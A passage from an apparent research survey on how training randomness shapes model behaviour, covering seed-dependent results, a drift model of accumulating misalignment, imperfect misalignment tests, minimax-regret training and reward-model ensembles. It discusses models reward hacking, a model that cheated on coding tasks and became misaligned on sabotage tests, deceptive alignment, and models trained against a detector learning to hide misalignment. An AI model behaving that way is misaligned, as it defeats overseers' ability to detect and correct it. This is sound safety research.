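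The results at 1.3 billion and 3 billion weights come from different data and tests, so size may not explain the contrast. Three runs can also easily miss an outlier, though *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports a set of three that included one. With one training method at 1.3 billion weights, two runs finished normally and training broke down in the third.

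### Results that split into two groups

With hundreds of seeds, researchers can see the whole distribution of results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each model size.

At many sizes, some models handled the longer numbers well, others mostly failed, and few were in between. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss instead of an all-or-nothing score, which can create such a split artificially because one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong.

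The smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, and the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually as the researchers added more layers.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain larger models hundreds of times, so they took two published models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this with 80 different sets of random weights.

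When questions made up 10% of the text, the 0.5-billion-weight models fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The 1.5-billion-weight models all scored around 25% or higher.

But runs of the larger model also split when the questions made up a smaller share of the text. Its size reduced the amount of relevant data it needed but didn't remove the effect of chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models made five passes through the data and the smaller ones made two.

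In a grammar experiment, training runs of larger models differed from one another, while runs of smaller models did not. The models learned to turn statements into questions, and every training example fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the shortcut gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

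Zhao and colleagues trained models with 80 random seeds at each size. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were individually more consistent, but they varied more between runs.

This is closer to goal misgeneralisation than most seed effects in language models, because the models that scored 0% reliably applied the wrong rule, although it was a rule of grammar and not a goal. The training text also included sentences that the model only had to copy. Filling this part with sentences that favoured the correct rule made models more likely to learn it, but with some seeds they still learned the shortcut.

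### How a gradual change looks sudden

When researchers train only one model at each size, as they usually do, some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao and colleagues argue that the probability of a model learning such an ability may rise smoothly with size.

Suppose a successful model scores 90% on some test and an unsuccessful one scores 5%. The table shows the results two researchers might get if each trained one model at each of five sizes.

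| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Average of many runs | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

Researcher A would conclude that the ability appears at size 4. Researcher B would see it appear, vanish and return. With only one run per size, neither could see that the average rises by 17 points at every step.

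The probability of success doesn't always rise with model size. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count, with 250 seeds per size. As the models became wider, the share that could count beyond the lengths they were trained on first fell and then rose. The successful models kept improving with width, so the dip in average performance came from a lower chance of success.

### Three fine-tuning runs at 35 billion weights

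Fine-tuning gives some evidence from larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model to reason in Greek, using three seeds and training a small set of added weights. The model has about 35 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion for any one token.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
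|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers measured. The largest of those effects was 6.9 points, which they confirmed by comparing 15 separately trained models. Most of their other comparisons used single runs, and they concluded that differences of that size could be noise.

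Changing the seed could also affect only one kind of answer. In one case, the share of true statements that a model recognised as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it called them "unknown" instead, while its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change.

Two of the seeds scored about 76 and the other about 69, which might mean that training occasionally goes wrong, but three runs are too few to show that the scores form two clusters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

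All three models reasoned in Greek, as their roughly 59,000 training examples did. The use of Greek was at its maximum, so it could hardly vary. The length of the reasoning could vary more, but it only ranged from 132 to 152 words, compared with about 1,010 for the original model. The examples may have determined the language and length of the reasoning but left more to chance in how the model handled logic and answer formats.

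These runs all started from the same pretrained model. They show that the seed can still matter when someone fine-tunes a model of this size, but not how much two separate pretraining runs would differ.

### If the split concerned an unintended behaviour

Suppose that the two groups of runs differed in whether they had some unintended behaviour, rather than in an ability developers want, such as addition or question answering. If p is the share of runs with the behaviour, two independent runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50% but only about 2% when p is 1% or 99%. Variation between runs could therefore shrink because growth had made the behaviour either rare or nearly universal.

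In the grammar experiment, most six-layer models learned the correct rule completely, but few three-layer models did. If larger models more often learn what their designers intended, p could fall as models grow. However, a larger model that did learn the wrong rule might follow it more consistently.

A larger model could also be capable of a behaviour that smaller models are not. Deceptive alignment, for example, would require a model to understand its own training, which a small model may be unable to do. Runs of a small model without the behaviour would then be little evidence about a larger one. In the addition experiment, 200 models below the minimum size would all have failed on the longer numbers, and a developer could have learned nothing from those failures about slightly larger models.

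Even a gradual rise could surprise a developer who trains one model per generation. Suppose p is 20%, 40% and 60% in three successive generations. The first two models have a 48% chance of both lacking the behaviour, and the third has a 60% chance of having it. The developer might blame something new in the third generation, although the risk was already substantial in the first.

None of these experiments shows whether p would rise or fall for a real unintended goal as models grow. The direction would depend on the training data and on which goals larger models learn most easily.

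### Sizes that nobody has repeated

The largest models that van der Wal and colleagues mention in a set of repeated pretraining runs are ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights each. Madaan and colleagues trained them in 2024 on 210 billion tokens each, but have not made them public. There appear to be no published sets of repeated pretraining runs for larger models, including the much larger ones at the frontier.

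Repeated training runs are uncommon even for models below 7 billion weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-weight models only once per recipe because of the cost. Research on behaviour has used repeated runs over a smaller range of model sizes than research on test scores. The refusal study includes repeated pretraining runs only for models of up to about a billion weights, and Tice and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models only once.

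## Selecting and testing models when outcomes vary

A developer who can afford only one large training run has to test the resulting model and correct the faults the tests find. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) propose the drift hypothesis, in which misalignment could still build up because random changes keep occurring during training and developers detect and correct only some of the misalignment that results.

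The drift hypothesis is a third view of how chance matters. It holds that a model that starts out well can go wrong later, and that the risk can grow with every round of further training. The first two views concern which solution a training run finds.

### How drift could accumulate

Clymer and colleagues compare drift to entropy. Shuffling an ordered pack of cards almost always leaves it disordered, because there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. If there are also far more ways for a model to be misaligned than aligned, random changes will tend to make it less aligned unless something keeps correcting it.

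Let m be the probability that a model has some undetected misalignment. If each round of training introduces it in an aligned model with probability d and removes it from a misaligned one with probability r, then

m_next = m + d(1 − m) − r·m

If each round of training has a 0.5% chance (d) of making an aligned model misaligned, and misalignment is never reversed, the model has a 39% chance of being misaligned after 100 rounds. If each round also has a 5% chance (r) of reversing misalignment, the chance that the model is misaligned levels off at d/(d + r), or about 9%. If r is only 0.5%, that chance reaches 32% after 100 rounds and approaches 50% in the long run. The long-run risk therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, and nobody has measured either for a frontier model.

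Correcting a known fault might also reverse undetected misalignment if both have the same cause. But the correction can be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks to earn reward, then became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it stayed misaligned in agentic tasks. This supports the claim that undetected misalignment can survive correction, but not that misalignment arises at random, because training had rewarded the cheating.

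Evidence also suggests that much of the change has a predictable direction. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures 15 aspects of alignment before and after training on new tasks. Safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the most vulnerable. Training on example answers caused the largest changes, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers caused smaller ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, among harmless training examples, those with large gradients weaken alignment most. The proposed reason is that these examples pull the model back towards its behaviour before alignment training.

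If the changes always push in the same direction, they could add up faster than random ones, but developers could predict and counteract them. The evidence on random changes comes mostly from simulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a model by Lam and colleagues in which the behaviour of agents that learn from experience spreads out unless something actively pulls it back.

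Random changes might also mostly damage a model's abilities instead of giving it a new goal, just as a random change to an engine usually makes it run worse. Ordinary tests would catch that damage. But these changes come from training that rewards competence, so a model's motives could change while its abilities stay intact. The agents that ran past the coin, for example, were still skilful. It is not known whether many small changes would add up to a consistent goal or partly cancel out.

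### Selecting models with an imperfect test

Testing can lower the risk of accepting a misaligned model even when it misses some. Suppose 5% of models are misaligned and tests catch 80% of those. Of 1,000 models, 50 are misaligned and 10 of them pass. If all 950 aligned models also pass, 10 of the 960 accepted models are misaligned, or about 1%.

This works if the risk is independent across runs. If the risk is shared, because 5% of recipes always produce misaligned models, retraining from new seeds until a model passes doesn't help. A developer with a bad recipe would need five attempts on average, if the test's errors are independent, and the model that passed would still be misaligned. So 5% of developers would end up with a misaligned model, the same as without testing. The test helps them only if they treat a failure as evidence against the recipe and change it.

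How a developer uses a test also matters. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares selecting models that pass a test with training models to pass it. In its example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of every 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a developer who discards every failure and tries another idea at random ends up with an aligned model half the time. This takes between five and six training runs on average.

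If the developer instead penalises failure during training, the post's author expects the chance of alignment to stay at about 10%. In the example, a small change in weights can make a misaligned model pass, so training would probably teach it to hide its misalignment. The author concedes that selection also achieves little when the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

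A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, objects that training on a test can also make models better. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after a pass = (P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)) × odds of alignment before the test

Training on the test may make a pass less informative but raise the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested. Suppose training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but half of the misaligned models now pass instead of a tenth. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then (0.9/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.2, or a probability of about 55%, slightly better than selection alone. According to the reply, such a gain is more likely early in training, before a model can fool the test.

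The author also doubts that separate attempts are independent, since the same people usually devise them and the runs may differ in only a few settings. A failed run should therefore lower a developer's confidence in similar runs. Using failures to find out which training ideas are bad would be better than just trying another run.

### What a few runs can reveal

To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, a researcher needs

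n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

runs, where p is the probability of the outcome in each run. For an outcome as rare as the one unusual agent among 512, that is about 1,530 runs.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten models with 7 billion weights each that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. Chang and colleagues estimate that training each one took about 15,000 hours on an A100, an NVIDIA chip. The table shows how high the rate of a behaviour could be if a researcher never saw it. At each rate shown, the researcher would have a 5% chance of never seeing the behaviour.

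| Runs without the behaviour | Rate that would still give this result 5% of the time | Cost at 15,000 A100-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 15,000 |
| 3 | 63% | 45,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 150,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 1.5 million |
| 1,530 | 0.2% | 23 million |

A cluster of 1,000 such chips would need about two years and seven months for the last row. The figures in the table also apply only if the test catches every case. If it misses a fifth of cases, ten clean runs are compatible with a rate of 32%, and finding the one-in-512 outcome takes about 1,900 runs.

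A few runs give a much better estimate of an average than one run does. In Chang and colleagues' study of 150 safety-trained models, estimating a data recipe's average failure rate from one model had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the recipes' averages. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons.

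With three base models per recipe and one post-training seed each, the standard error fell to 1.99 points, as expected from averaging three independent results (3.44/√3 ≈ 1.99). By the same rule, reducing it to 1 point would take about 12 base models per recipe.

Repeating only post-training takes less compute but leaves out the variation from pretraining, which also affects which attacks work. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, pieces of text designed to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs when only the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed changed. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points, a new pretraining run reversed their order about a quarter of the time. A developer who pretrains a model again therefore can't assume that the attacks found on the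 old model are still the most important to fix.

### More varied training data

Because finding rare outcomes takes so many training runs, it may be better to change training so that fewer runs go wrong. One way is to include situations where pursuing the intended goal requires different actions from pursuing its likely proxies. Moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun levels made a large difference.

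The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from an unintended one depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked almost as well as going to the cheese. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two. The share was similar in a game with keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

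Their first theorem shows why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 in any level, and only 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training can stop at any agent whose average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop at this one. The theorem shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it does.

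### Minimax-regret training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that makes such rare levels count for more. An agent's regret on a level is the best expected reward that any agent could earn there minus what this agent earns. If V is the expected reward, the regret of agent π on level θ is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Ordinary training optimises for average reward, whereas minimax-regret training is designed to minimise the agent's worst regret. The corner-seeking agent has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret is 1 on a level where it misses the cheese. An adversary, a program that chooses training levels with high regret, would keep presenting such levels until the agent learned to find the cheese.

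If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its expected reward is provably within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same set. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels are in the original training data, provided that the agent can observe the whole level, the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels, and the adversary can find them.

Real adversaries are imperfect. One version stored high-regret levels and replayed them, and a more advanced one also made random edits to them. When 1% of levels in the corner game were distinguishing levels, both versions produced agents that found the cheese, while ordinary training didn't. When given the exact best possible reward for each level, the more advanced version worked in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

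Outside a simple maze, a developer rarely knows the best possible reward. When the researchers estimated it from the best score seen so far, the advanced method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents seldom earned a high reward by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimate was too low and regret on those levels appeared low. If training included no distinguishing levels, the method worked only when its edits could create some.

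This is good evidence that choosing levels by regret can reduce goal misgeneralisation in small games. The main results are averages over several seeds, so they don't show whether the method also prevents rare outliers. The method offers less protection against deceptive alignment, because a model that behaves perfectly on every training level has no regret for the adversary to find.

### Models trained to disagree

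Retraining from new seeds may produce several models that all rely on the same feature. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead train a set of models together and penalise them for depending on the input in similar ways. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two models' outputs with respect to the same input, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

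(g₁ · g₂)² / (‖g₁‖² · ‖g₂‖²)

In the earlier example with two instruments, a model's gradient is its pair of weights. Two models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) have a penalty of about 0.37. Two models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a penalty of zero, because each relies on a different instrument. Both pairs of models fit the training data perfectly, but the second makes the ambiguity much easier to see.

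A second penalty discourages models from satisfying the first through meaningless differences, such as sensitivity to single pixels. In one experiment, three models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures but relied on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues note that different initial weights alone don't always produce models that differ this much.

They report that some of the models, and combinations of selected features, did better under new conditions. But ordinary accuracy can't be used to choose which models to keep, since all of them do well on the training distribution. The developer needs another criterion, such as test data from the new conditions or an expert's knowledge of the task. The method can therefore show that a task is ambiguous, but someone still has to specify the intended solution. Their experiments used image tasks, so they don't show whether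 the method would uncover different goals in an agent or a large language model.

### Reward models from different seeds

Chance can also affect what a language model is trained to do. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the other model can learn to give answers of that kind, which researchers call reward hacking.

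Random errors in the scores can make the average outcome worse even if they cancel out across answers. Suppose a model produces one good answer worth 1 and ten bad answers worth 0. The reward model scores the good answer correctly. It scores each bad answer at 2 with 10% probability and slightly below 0 otherwise, so its errors average zero. There is a 65% chance that a bad answer gets the highest score. If the developer averages the scores of five reward models with independent errors, that chance falls to about 8%. If all five overrate the same answers, the chance stays at 65%.

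Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles. They pretrained five language models from different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on both summaries and chat.

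The researchers then compared single reward models with ensembles of five. Summaries selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat those from the starting model in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and to 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it might share some of the errors of the models being tested. A separate language model that hadn't seen this data also rated the results from single reward models as significantly worse.

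This is some of the most direct evidence that chance can raise the average amount of unintended behaviour, because averaging over seeds improved the typical result. The effect depends on a search for high scores, which turns random errors into a systematic bias. It doesn't follow that noise in the initial weights of an ordinary network has the same effect on its goals.

Ensembles of reward models also failed when their members shared an error. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. The reward models all gave these patterns high scores, so averaging the scores didn't help.

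Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for this limit. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance only as much as 1.67 independent ones would, and a hundred reduce it less than two independent ones would.

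Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model scores an answer 3 points too high, the models agree as closely as they would if the answer deserved the higher score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone can't distinguish these two cases, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality.

Disagreement between reward models is still useful for finding certain bad answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes two reward models trained from different seeds. Their disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but on answers generated to make them disagree, more disagreement usually meant a worse answer (a correlation of −0.70).

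Other ways of combining the scores include taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the methods they tried. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for training one reward model to predict a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. That could represent uncertainty better, but errors in the preference data could still lead the model to predict a narrow range around a wrong reward.

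### Exact reruns

Exact reproducibility helps researchers find out why a run produced an unintended behaviour. They can repeat the run, save the model more often and look for the point at which the behaviour appeared. They can then change one batch or reward and see whether the behaviour still develops. Without exact reproducibility, a different result might come from hardware noise rather than the change.

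Researchers could also restart a run from several points in training, using different random batches each time. If half of the restarts from step 10,000 led to the unintended behaviour but nearly all of those from step 50,000 did, the outcome probably became fixed between those steps. This would distinguish behaviour caused by chance early in the run from behaviour that the whole training recipe tends to produce.

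Repeating a training run exactly doesn't make the model safer, because it also reproduces any unintended goal. Ten identical reruns provide no more evidence about other seeds than one run does.
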